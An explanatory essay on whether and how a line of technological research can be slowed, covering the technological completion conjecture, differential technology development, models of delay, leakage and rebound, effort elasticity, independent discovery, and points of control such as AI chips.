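# How to find out whether a line of technological research can be slowed

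## What it means to slow a research direction

Governments, funders and scientists sometimes try to make a branch of research advance more slowly than it otherwise would. They may fear an accident or a weapon, or object to the work on moral grounds, and established industries have pressed for restrictions simply to keep a competitor out. A research direction is a branch of work aimed at a particular capability, such as cheap uranium enrichment or the cloning of mammals, regardless of the method used or the institution doing the work. A brake is any measure intended to slow a research direction, such as a funding rule, a ban, a moratorium (an agreed temporary stop), an export control, or a norm within a profession. People disagree about whether brakes work, partly because they use "slowing" to mean several different things.

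The most general reason for doubt is the "technological completion conjecture", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture would be false if some possible capability were so hard that even endless effort never reached it, or if people never developed a technology that they could have, while the rest of science continued. But Bostrom expects people to obtain neglected capabilities eventually, either because an indirect route opens up or because general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

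If the conjecture is true, nobody can permanently avoid an important capability without ending research altogether, but a delay of two years or two centuries is still possible. Bostrom accepts in the same passage that society may reach some capabilities sooner by directing research money towards them, and he notes that having a capability does not imply using it. Anders Sandberg, who takes the conjecture seriously in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an example of a long delay. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had completed most of it by 1991, though the machining tolerances of Babbage's own day would probably have sufficed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives another example. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until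 1939. Neither delay resulted from an effort to slow research, but both show that feasibility alone does not determine when a technology arrives, which leaves open the possibility of slowing one deliberately.

Another doubt is whether a slowdown can last, and it goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can we survive technology?* Von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, dismissed the inhibition of particular technologies as a "pseudosolution". He argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so interwoven that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would hold any one of them back. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Everyone who had worked to keep classified military science apart from open science, he wrote, knew that success was transient, "lasting perhaps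 half a decade". He guessed that a division of any technical field into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within ten years. Because harmful techniques have military value, states gain by breaking a ban, so it would have to hold worldwide. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already settled its international problems. He thought the most important reason was that prohibition is contrary to the ethos of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

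Von Neumann was very well placed to make the half-decade estimate, but he cites no cases for it. The estimate also concerns how long people can keep a secret, not how long a discovery is delayed if fewer people look for it. He grants that even a few years' gain may be important in military classification, but he objects that a separation of harmful from useful technology would have to last. Matt Clancy replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that several years of steering, which von Neumann seems to have thought feasible, could be quite valuable if a transformative technology (Clancy has artificial intelligence in mind) may arrive soon. Grace suspects that people make a more general error, treating a stop that cannot last forever as no delay at all. She calls this a bad mental habit, though she allows that she may be unfair to the people she describes.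 Neither Bostrom's conjecture nor von Neumann's essay settles how many years a research direction can be delayed, or what would be lost by delaying it.

### Differential technology development

Delaying a technology by a few years is most valuable when somebody can use the time. Differential technology development is based on this idea. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the strategy as delaying the use of dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He favored it because he doubted that a ban could be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least for a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large plants. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, he thought, but a single breach could be irreversible if the weapon copies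 itself in the natural environment. People can still affect the rate at which technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, present a peer-reviewed version of the idea under a new name. Their model case is low-emission energy, where societies already manage the timing of technologies to limit harm. They write that the strategy requires people to be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change the relative timing of advances. They think both are sometimes feasible.

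Speeding up protective research may not be enough, so the strategy also needs an effective way to slow harmful research. Suppose a harmful capability would arrive in ten years and the protection against it in sixteen, leaving people exposed for six years. Extra money brings the protection forward by two years, which cuts the exposure to four. More money may not help further, because protective research has other bottlenecks and some of it also serves the harmful side; Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, counts developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security. Closing the remaining gap then requires delaying the harmful capability by four years without delaying the protection. If the two kinds of work share laboratories and methods, as von Neumann thought they nearly always do, a measure that delays the harm by four years might also delay the protection by three,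 and so shorten the exposure by only one year.

Opinions differ on how much to rely on the slowing half of differential technological development. Sandberg found no completely effective ban among the historical cases he reviewed, and he prefers to put effort into speeding up safety devices, defences and harmless substitutes. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismisses imperfect bans too quickly. He observes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he is still better off with them. He offers nuclear engineering as a plausible example. Public opposition did not stop nuclear power overall, but it seems to have made certain nuclear technologies so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. One could object that those technologies then never had large commercial potential, so they don't contradict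 Bostrom's view that a technology with such potential is probably unstoppable. Nielsen replies that commercial potential is far from intrinsic to a technology, since public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. That seems right, and it weakens the sceptical argument a good deal, because people can then slow a technology by making it unprofitable.

Nielsen also points out that choosing which research to slow is hard, because well-informed people disagree, often with great confidence, about which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. An effort to slow research may therefore succeed but hold back the wrong direction. Many analysts argued that a missile shield, which looks defensive, would make its owner more willing to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, but Nielsen doubts that many people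 would now include superintelligence.

Foresight of this sort runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they cannot tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. A technology is therefore easiest to slow when the case for slowing it is weakest. Sandberg adds that the people with most at stake are rarely aware of a technology while they could still have the most influence on it. Collingridge's remedy, which he called intelligent trial and error, was to keep technologies flexible and changes manageable so that people learn from mistakes before those mistakes become serious. The dilemma also applies to methods of slowing research. It would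 be most useful to know whether a method works before anyone needs it, but at that stage few people have a reason to find out.

### Slower work and later dates

Grace, writing about AI, counts three kinds of action as slowing. People can reduce the speed of progress in general, for example through lower funding for the whole field. They can shift effort away from work that leads more directly to danger. Or they can halt a category of work until they have strong confidence in its safety, which for some systems might mean stopping permanently. None of these actions automatically makes a capability arrive later.

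A lower rate of work, a move to a safer branch and a later date for a worrying capability are separate outcomes that each need their own evidence, and an attempt to slow research can achieve one and fail at the others. When funding falls generally, managers who lose a tenth of their budget tend to drop the projects they value least. The few projects on which the capability depends may lose nothing, so the field produces less but the capability arrives no later. Shifting effort to another branch can delay the capability while the field as a whole keeps its pace or even speeds up, but the supposedly safer branch may turn out to lead to the same capability sooner. If a category of work is stopped, its researchers may later return to it with better instruments and make up the lost time.

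Clancy asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science, and he distinguishes declining to do so from trying to slow science down. Declining is a milder policy that aims only to avoid adding speed. It may still affect the date of a capability as much as a deliberate slowdown of the same size.

Whether work can be slowed also depends on its stage. Research finds out how a thing can work, development turns the finding into something usable, and deployment puts it into people's hands. Sandberg judges research and commercialisation to be more sensitive to bans than technologies themselves. His clearest case is recreational drugs, whose production and use remain widespread after decades of enforcement, while scientific research into their use shrank drastically. Smugglers are already breaking the law, whereas scientists mostly work in the open, inside organisations that try to obey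 it, and depend on other people for money and standing. Whether drug prohibition failed or succeeded therefore depends on whether one looks at drug use or at research. A rule can also act on deployment alone. An American statute of 2006 barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. By Sandberg's account, it prevented the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans, though it did not outlaw the activity and some people got round it.

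Von Neumann would have doubted that the stages can be separated so neatly, since he thought invention and development were hardly separable from the underlying scientific inquiry. He was partly right, because a rule against use removes the reward for development and, in time, some of the money for research. But the strength of this effect varies from case to case, which is a reason to judge each stage separately. Grace's list of valuable technologies held back by concern about safety or ethics includes both slow research and slow uptake. That suits her purpose of showing that restraint is ordinary, but a reader who wants evidence about slowing research first has to separate the two kinds of case.

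### Delay, leakage and rebound

The delay that a brake causes is the difference between two dates:

D = T(with brake) − T(without brake)

Each T is the date on which anyone in the world first reaches a stated capability. The definition covers the whole world because one country can easily delay its own work while a neighbour still reaches the capability on the original date, which makes D zero. T(without brake) is the counterfactual date on which someone would first have reached the capability if nobody had applied the brake.

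Nobody can observe both dates, because a government either applies a brake, which leaves T(without brake) unknown, or doesn't, which leaves T(with brake) unknown. The 1977 treaty on environmental modification, which forbids hostile changes to the weather with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, illustrates the problem. Militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist, and Sandberg places the treaty among the more successful restraints. He also reports that the cloud seeding tried during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable. Perhaps no army would have mastered the weather by now anyway, in which case the treaty has so far delayed nothing, but the weapon would also be absent if the treaty had ended a programme that would have succeeded in the 1990s. Every estimate of D therefore relies on a substitute for the missing date, such as an earlier forecast, a similar technology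 that nobody restrained, or a model of how progress responds to effort.

Two processes shrink D. The first is leakage, the share of the stopped work that other people, places or methods take up. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which ruled out federal funding for most work on embryonic stem cells. According to Sandberg, private funders continued to support the research, and American states funded it to keep it from moving overseas. He gives no figure for the share they replaced. Work can also leak into a new method. Underground chemists, for example, design new drugs to evade the legal restrictions on existing ones. Bostrom's indirect technological route is the same kind of leakage, spread over a much longer time.

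A worked example shows how quickly a large measure becomes a small one. Let a country do 60 per cent of the world's work in some research direction, and let a brake cut that country's work by 40 per cent. The gross cut in the world's work is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24 per cent. If others take up half of the lost work, the net cut is 12 per cent. In general:

net cut = (country's share) × (cut within the country) × (1 − leakage)

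The minister who announces the measure will cite 40 per cent, but the figure that matters for the date of the capability is 12 per cent. With leakage of one, the measure only moves the work elsewhere. Leakage can even exceed one if the announcement prompts rivals to hurry and do more work than the country gave up, and D may then be negative. The formula assumes that a year of work is equally productive everywhere, which overstates the effect of leakage when displaced researchers lack equipment or experienced colleagues in their new home.

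To turn the cut into a delay, we also need the effort elasticity, which is the percentage change in the rate of progress for a one per cent change in research effort. Suppose for simplicity that the elasticity is one and that the capability was ten years away at the old pace. At 88 per cent of that pace, it takes 10 ÷ 0.88 = 11.4 years, a delay of about sixteen months. Without leakage, the pace would have been 76 per cent and the capability would have taken 13.2 years, a delay of a little over three years, so leakage of one half removes more than half of the delay.

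Rebound is faster progress after the release of a brake, which cancels part of the delay. Sandberg describes research on psychedelic drugs as rebounding now that attitudes have shifted. Rebound can be expected because researchers keep their ideas during a stop, neighbouring fields go on improving the instruments, and funders may want to catch up. Suppose that the country in the example lifts its brake after two years. The world has then lost 12 per cent of two years' work, or 0.24 of a year (just under three months). If the field afterwards runs 10 per cent faster than before, it makes up the whole loss in 2.4 years, well before the capability was due, and D is zero. If the faster pace lasts only one year, 0.14 of a year remains, or about seven weeks.

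A measurement taken while a restriction is in force can badly overstate the delay it causes, but can also understate that delay. Sandberg reports that secrecy orders on American patents reduced follow-on invention and commercialisation even when officials later rescinded the orders. Such a restriction continues to slow research after it is lifted because the people who would have built on the idea have moved on to other work.

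### Yardsticks

Anyone estimating D has to decide what to count. Staff and money are inputs to research, while papers, patents, unit cost, performance and milestones are different kinds of output. All seven measures are in use, and each misses at least one likely effect of a brake.

| Yardstick | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open publication | Work in firms and secret programmes; differences in importance between papers |
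| Patents | Claims to inventions that somebody hopes to sell or license | Trade secrets and secrecy orders; the years between the work and the published patent |
| Staff | People assigned to the work | Skill and equipment; researchers who rename a project and carry on |
| Money | Budgets of the funders that report them | Private and foreign funders; changes in the price of equipment |
| Unit cost | How cheaply makers can supply a product | Anything before there is a product; costs that come from regulation or raw materials |
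| Performance | The best result that anyone has made public | Unpublished systems; abilities outside the chosen test |
| Date of a milestone | The arrival of the capability itself | Everything before the arrival; progress just short of the definition |

Papers are the easiest thing to count and perhaps the easiest to misread. In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to withhold nuclear results from publication so as not to help Germany, which Grace cites as a model for limiting the spread of research. A count of papers from those years would have suggested that American work on fission was dwindling while the United States was building the bomb. Spending figures are misleading in a similar way when they cover only the funder that restricted its support. After 1996, federal spending records would have suggested that American research on human embryos had almost stopped.

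Unit cost has a subtler defect. In Nielsen's account of nuclear engineering, opposition slowed development by raising its cost. If so, the rising cost caused the slowdown, and reading it as a sign that engineers had stopped learning confuses cause with effect. Performance is closer to what people care about, but it often improves in jumps, so three years without improvement may or may not mean that the research has been slowed.

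Only the date of a milestone is in the same unit as D. The other yardsticks have to be converted into years, which requires assumptions like the elasticity of one above. But each milestone arrives only once, usually too late to guide the decision, and people argue about what counts as reaching it. For example, a historian who insists on the complete machine will date Babbage's engine later than 1991.

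It makes sense to define the capability in writing before the restraint begins, and then to track several measures worldwide, both for the restrained direction and for a neighbouring unrestrained one. The measures should be worldwide because national figures miss leakage abroad. Disagreements between the measures are also informative. If one country's budgets fall but the world's best performance keeps improving at its old pace, the likely explanations are leakage, a low elasticity, or a lag between spending and results. Staff numbers in other countries would help to distinguish between these.

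Two questions remain about any particular research direction. The first is whether it has a tractable brake, which is one that some identifiable actor could apply with a bearable sacrifice and that would cause a worthwhile delay. A treaty that no state will sign has no actor to apply it. Halting all of biology would cause a long delay but require a sacrifice nobody would accept, and a ban in one small country may require little sacrifice but achieve nothing. The second question is whether it is acceptable to find out by trying. A trial postponement, which holds a research direction back partly to learn whether doing so works, would let people observe a brake in operation instead of arguing about it from Bostrom's conjecture or von Neumann's half decade. It would still leave T(without brake) unobserved, and the burden of the experiment would fall on the people waiting for the capability.

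## How progress responds to the effort put in

A brake takes effort away from a research direction, so it causes a delay only where progress depends on effort. The example of the country with 60 per cent of the world's work assumed an effort elasticity of one. This may be about right in some fields. In others, most progress may come from outside, through better instruments or discoveries in neighbouring fields, and even a severe cut would then change little. Researchers have studied this relationship using factory records, research budgets and the history of who discovered what first, and each kind of record is used with a different model.

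### Experience curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production, conjectured that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this relationship an experience curve. Costs can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with a product's own history, such as cheaper materials or better machine tools, so a fuller version adds a time trend:

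log(cost) = a − b × log(cumulative output) − g × t

Here a sets the starting cost, b measures the effect of experience, and g is the yearly fall in cost that happens regardless of output. With b at 0.33, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a fifth. Estimating b and g requires data on unit cost and output for many periods, plus some figure for the units built before the records begin. Limiting production of one product slows the fall in cost that comes from experience, but does not change g.

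Ordinary records rarely let anyone tell b from g. If output grows by 20 per cent a year, cumulative output also grows by about 20 per cent a year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line over time. If cost falls by 10 per cent a year over the same period, the data fit b = 0.5 with no time trend just as well as b = 0 with a time trend of 10 per cent, or any combination in between for which 0.2 × b + g = 0.1. If experience stopped growing, cost would stop falling in the first case but would keep falling by 10 per cent a year in the second.

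Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this in 2014. As an invented example, suppose that experience has no effect on cost, that cost falls by 5 per cent a year for outside reasons, and that demand grows by 5 per cent a year at a constant price. If each 1 per cent off the price adds 1 per cent to sales, output grows by 10 per cent a year. An analyst who relates cost to cumulative output alone will find b = 0.5 and wrongly conclude that experience cuts cost by 29 per cent per doubling.

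Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, got around both problems by studying American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs largely determined what the government bought. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output tracked time less closely than it does in peacetime. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the next spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously.

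In the 2020 working paper, Lafond and colleagues used three sets of data: monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products; and ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. In each set, they related the change in log cost to the change in log cumulative output, their measure of experience, with a constant to capture the time trend. The time trend accounted for 33 per cent of the fall in labour hours, 60 per cent for unit costs and 54 per cent for contract prices. They conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally.

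The equal split is an average over uneven results. The Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, paid rising prices, and the economists left it out of their pooled estimate. When they allowed each of the other branches its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original figure. Different assumptions about pre-war output often raised the time trend's share, but only implausible ones raised it above about 70 per cent. The time trend is also unlikely to be all background progress. In the labour data it is about 29 per cent a year, which probably includes the effect of new plant and machinery that the war effort paid for. Restricting a whole industry might therefore reduce part of g as well.

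Even so, this is much better evidence than an ordinary experience curve, and it gives a usable rule of thumb. If cost falls by 10 per cent a year, half from experience and half from time, then halving the growth of experience removes a quarter of the decline, and cost still falls by about 7.5 per cent a year. With the lowest and highest time shares from the three datasets, it would fall by 6.7 or 8 per cent. Halving output is a weaker measure than it sounds, because experience accumulates. If output drops by half once and then grows at 20 per cent a year as before, the growth of experience halves at first but climbs back towards 20 per cent, and cumulative output ends up at half of what it would have been. An equal split implies b = 0.25 here, so each level of cost then arrives about 1.7 years late.

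All of this concerns the cost of making something that already works. Nobody can gain production experience with a device that hasn't been invented, and Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee that found significant technological progress before commercial production began. They also lacked monthly data on research spending for each product, so they cannot say how much of the apparent effect of experience came from research that grew alongside it. The wartime study is therefore a good guide to slowing a product's spread by limiting its manufacture, but little more than an analogy for slowing its discovery.

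### The idea production function

Growth economists model discovery more directly, with an equation for the output of new ideas:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the yield of a crop or the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. S is research effort, in people or in money, and θ is a constant for the field. The exponent λ is the effort elasticity. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones. Economists usually expect λ to be below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work (an effect called "stepping on toes") and because a growing field may have to hire less talented people.

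With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, halving research effort multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of one half, or 0.71. Progress slows by 29 per cent, and a capability that was ten years away is now 14.1 years away. The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Fall in the rate of progress if effort halves | New length of a ten-year wait | Cut in effort needed to double the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 10.7 years | 99.9% |
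| 0.2 | 13% | 11.5 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 14.1 years | 75% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 16.8 years | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 20 years | 50% |

With steady effort, the wait of 14.1 years holds for any value of φ. Dividing both sides by A^φ and rearranging gives A^(−φ) dA = θ × S^λ dt. The left side, summed from today's technology to the target, is the same however fast anyone works, so the capability arrives when S^λ, summed over the years, reaches a fixed total. Halving effort for only two years at λ = 0.5 loses 29 per cent of two years' progress, or about seven months, if there is no rebound. Growth in effort shortens the delay. If effort would have grown by 10 per cent a year and continues to do so from the halved level, the ten-year wait becomes about 13 years. The calculation assumes that the researchers' success doesn't draw more people into the field, though in a fashionable field it surely would.

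Published estimates of λ span nearly the whole range in the table. A review in the appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85. Most of the studies of American patents it covers give values between 0.12 and 0.34, with one at 0.56. The widest range within a single set of results, from 0.30 to 0.85, comes from a study of rich countries. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled estimates from the literature and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured effort by labour or allowed for links between countries.

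Other economists use much higher values. In the 2017 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, and they note that there is no consensus on the right value. They add that λ could exceed one if researchers benefit from each other's presence. The value may also differ between the short and the long run. Doubling a field within a year would produce a lot of duplication and poor hiring, but a field that doubles over decades can avoid much of this. Cuts could follow a similar pattern. If a sudden cut removes mostly duplicated work, the field will hardly slow at first, and the full effect will appear only later. This is a conjecture, since most of the data come from growing fields.

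The estimates differ so widely partly because λ and φ are as difficult to separate as experience and time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about the economy as a whole, and assumes λ = 0.75. The same difficulty arises with computer chips. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or roughly 6.8 per cent a year. Steady growth in the equation requires λ × 6.8 = (1 − φ) × 35. One solution is λ = 1 with φ = 0.81, and another is λ = 0.25 with φ = 0.95. Both fit the record, but if half of the world's chip researchers had left in 2014, progress would have slowed by 50 per cent under the first solution and by 16 per cent under the second. The 18-fold rise shows only that a constant number of researchers would not have sustained the growth, although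 people sometimes take it as proof that extra effort achieves little.

The data are also weaker than the equation suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods and points out that it is often unclear which effort to count. For chess programs, it could be the few people working on the leading engines or everyone working on game-playing software. The efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, and neither count would include most of the research that made neural networks possible. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they did not know how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. As a minimum test, Erdil and colleagues ask whether a measure of effort explains progress better than assuming that λ is zero, and in practice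 it often does not.

That failure doesn't show that effort is irrelevant. If the measure of effort is wrong, progress will seem not to respond to it, and the estimate of λ will be too low. Patent counts are especially prone to this, because a change in patent law can alter the count without altering the research. The low average in the literature may therefore understate what a brake can do, although there is little direct evidence for the benchmark of one either. The net cut of 12 per cent in the earlier example delayed a ten-year goal by sixteen months at λ = 1, but the delay is twelve months at 0.75, eight at 0.5 and only three at 0.2. Anyone planning a brake should therefore calculate the delay at several values of λ.

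The effect of a cut also depends on who leaves, which a single λ does not capture. The people a field hires last may be less productive than its average researcher, so a funder who cuts their jobs first would slow progress by less than λ implies for an across-the-board cut. A rule that stopped the two best laboratories could slow it by much more. Effort also includes equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimates, from two tasks in computer vision, that a cost-conscious firm would spend 29 to 44 per cent of its research budget on computing. In such a field, a policy that removes researchers but leaves the computers running removes only part of the effort.

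### Independent discovery

The idea production function treats progress as a smooth flow, which suits crop yields better than a single breakthrough. For a capability that somebody either has or hasn't achieved, it is more natural to count the teams that are trying. Let N teams work independently, each with a chance h of success in any year. If h is small, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is about N × h, and the expected wait is

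expected wait = 1 / (N × h)

With five teams and h = 0.1, somebody succeeds after two years on average. Removing one team adds six months to the wait, while going from two teams to one adds five years, bringing it to ten. If the last team leaves too, the capability never arrives. This is why stopping most of the teams may still cause only a modest delay.

The expected wait is inversely proportional to the number of teams, N, so the effort elasticity in this model is one. The model overstates how much cutting effort delays a discovery, because real teams are seldom independent. They read the same papers and wait for the same instruments. If all five teams need a microscope that another field will deliver in six years, and then work as before, the expected wait is eight years. Removing one team raises it to 8.5, so cutting effort by a fifth lengthens the wait by only about 6 per cent. Luck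 also makes the effect hard to detect. Even with five teams and no bottleneck, there is an 8 per cent chance that nobody succeeds within five years, so a single late discovery is weak evidence that anything held it back.

The model requires a count of the teams, including those that failed or worked in secret, and a value for h, which nobody observes. The best available clue is how often separate people make the same discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 examples. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected more cases in 1961, argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He also observed that people had independently described the idea of multiple discovery many times since at least the early nineteenth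 century (the blog (Roughly) Daily, 2025). If Merton was right, removing any one scientist or laboratory should make little difference.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show only that duplication is possible. They leave out the discoveries that one person made alone, so they cannot reveal how often it happens. He reviews several attempts to measure the frequency:

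| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | 1.2% said that others had already anticipated their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Hill and Stein on protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases |
| Painter and colleagues on new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year in 5.6% of cases, which Clancy thinks too high |
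| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds on rival claims to one invention at the US patent office | At most about 0.02% of successful applications |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their models in a common database, usually confidentially before publication, so Hill and Stein could see both teams' finished work. The patent figure covers only disputes that reached a formal decision, and it surely misses people who dropped an invention after learning that someone else had it.

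Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. In the terms of the model, N × h for the remaining teams is about 0.025, and the expected wait is forty years. These figures are for the average paper, but people who want to slow research are more likely to target important problems, which attract more teams. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on duplicated structures collected 26 citations in five years against 17 for the others. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12 per cent, and the expected wait falls to ten years. Clancy assumed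 the 10 per cent rather than measuring it, but it seems right that the yearly chance is higher for important ideas.

Isolated scientific communities provide a rough check. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War, and some results on one side stayed unknown to the other for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. This shows that a large and able community can miss something that others have found. Nobody seems to have checked whether it also missed the most important results.

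Recorded duplicates may overstate how replaceable researchers are in other ways too. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes long and sometimes fierce disputes about what counts as the same idea, since two people may reach it by different routes and put it in different words. If a historian counts two loosely similar inventions as one, the list of duplicates grows, but either inventor alone might not have produced the capability being studied. The discoverers also belong to one community. Ione (1999) writes in *Multiple Discovery* that the concept is meant to convey that discoveries grow out of a continuing exchange among scientists. Two teams that build on the same published result cannot replace each other if a measure prevents that result from being published. Having several teams protects a research direction against the loss of one, but much less against a measure that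 affects them all at once.

Counting duplicate discoveries can also lead to an error in the opposite direction, because it misses teams that would have succeeded later. Once a discovery is public, those teams stop looking, so duplicates appear only when two teams finish close together. A team that was three years behind leaves no record that it would have made the discovery. Such a team matters most when only one country or laboratory is slowed, because it could still make the discovery elsewhere.

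The evidence points to a difference between ideas whose importance people can see in advance and ideas that look important only afterwards. Many people pursue the first kind, so stopping a few of them gains little time. The second kind may attract only one or two people, so it is unsurprising that nobody seriously tried to turn Fleming's mould into a drug for eleven years. Unfortunately, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, governments usually want to slow a line of research because its importance has become obvious, and by then more people are pursuing it.

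The three models don't show whether anyone is able to remove the effort. They take cumulative output, S and N as given, and the examples simply assume that these are halved. Cutting effort would slow a field with λ = 1, but that doesn't help a minister who has authority over only a twentieth of its researchers or who faces high leakage. Ordinary cuts hardly affect a field with λ = 0.2, yet if all the work depended on one machine, a single owner who could switch it off could still stop the field. Finding out which situation applies requires looking at who does the work, who pays for it and what they cannot do without.

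## Whether there is a point at which the work can be stopped

A point of control is an input, facility, funder or small group that the research needs and cannot readily replace. To find one, an assessor starts from the capability and works backwards through everything the work needs: materials, machines, buildings, trained people, money, and any knowledge that somebody could withhold. Most of these inputs are easy to replace. For each input, the assessor asks how many suppliers there are, how long researchers would need to replace it if they lost it, whether an outsider could see that they were using it, who else uses it, and who has the authority to withhold it.

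The replacement time matters most, because it limits the delay. If a laboratory can switch to another maker's microscope in three months, withholding the original delays the work by at most three months. The number of suppliers determines how many people have to cooperate. As with the independent teams in the discovery model, cutting off one supplier of five achieves little compared with cutting off the last. Visibility affects leakage, because a substitution has to be noticed before anyone can stop it. There must also be an authority able to withhold the input. Other uses determine the harm to bystanders. Electricity, for example, is visible, hard to replace and often supplied by one local company, but a government that cut it off to stop a laboratory would stop the neighbouring hospital as well.

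In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in effect go through such a list for artificial intelligence that would far exceed human ability at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a long halt. The best candidate they find is specialised computer chips, which semiconductor export controls also target. The chips are expensive, a leading model needs thousands of them, few companies can make them, and inspectors could look for them through supply records and power consumption. But the same chips run existing AI services, so the proposed agreement would leave them in operation under inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that this might let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties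 had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them.

People are a weaker point of control, because thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Algorithms are weaker still. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year. If this continues, a limit on unmonitored chips would have to become three times stricter every year to have the same effect, and 243 times stricter after five years. So even if chips look easy to control, limiting them depends on controlling algorithms too, which is much harder. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea.

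### Sandberg's conditions

An assessor with no time for a full list can start from past bans. Sandberg reviewed fewer than twenty attempts to restrict a technology, none of them completely effective, and drew from them three conditions for success and three for failure. Bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible (or the use is obvious), when few people want the technology, and when decisions and enforcement happen at a single point. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap and hard-to-monitor places, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

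The American government tried to limit the spread of both nuclear weapons materials and encryption for national security reasons, so the two make a useful contrast. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of advanced encryption, the software that makes messages unreadable to outsiders, partly because criminals might use it.

| | Nuclear weapons material | Encryption in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
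| Suppliers | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Anyone with a copy of the code |
| Time to replace | Usually years for a new plant | The time it takes to copy a file |
| Visibility | Large industrial sites, though some lie underground | Almost none |
| Other uses | Reactor fuel | Trade and private communication |
| Authority | Governments that own plants or export parts, and those able to put pressure on them | The US government, over exports from its own territory |

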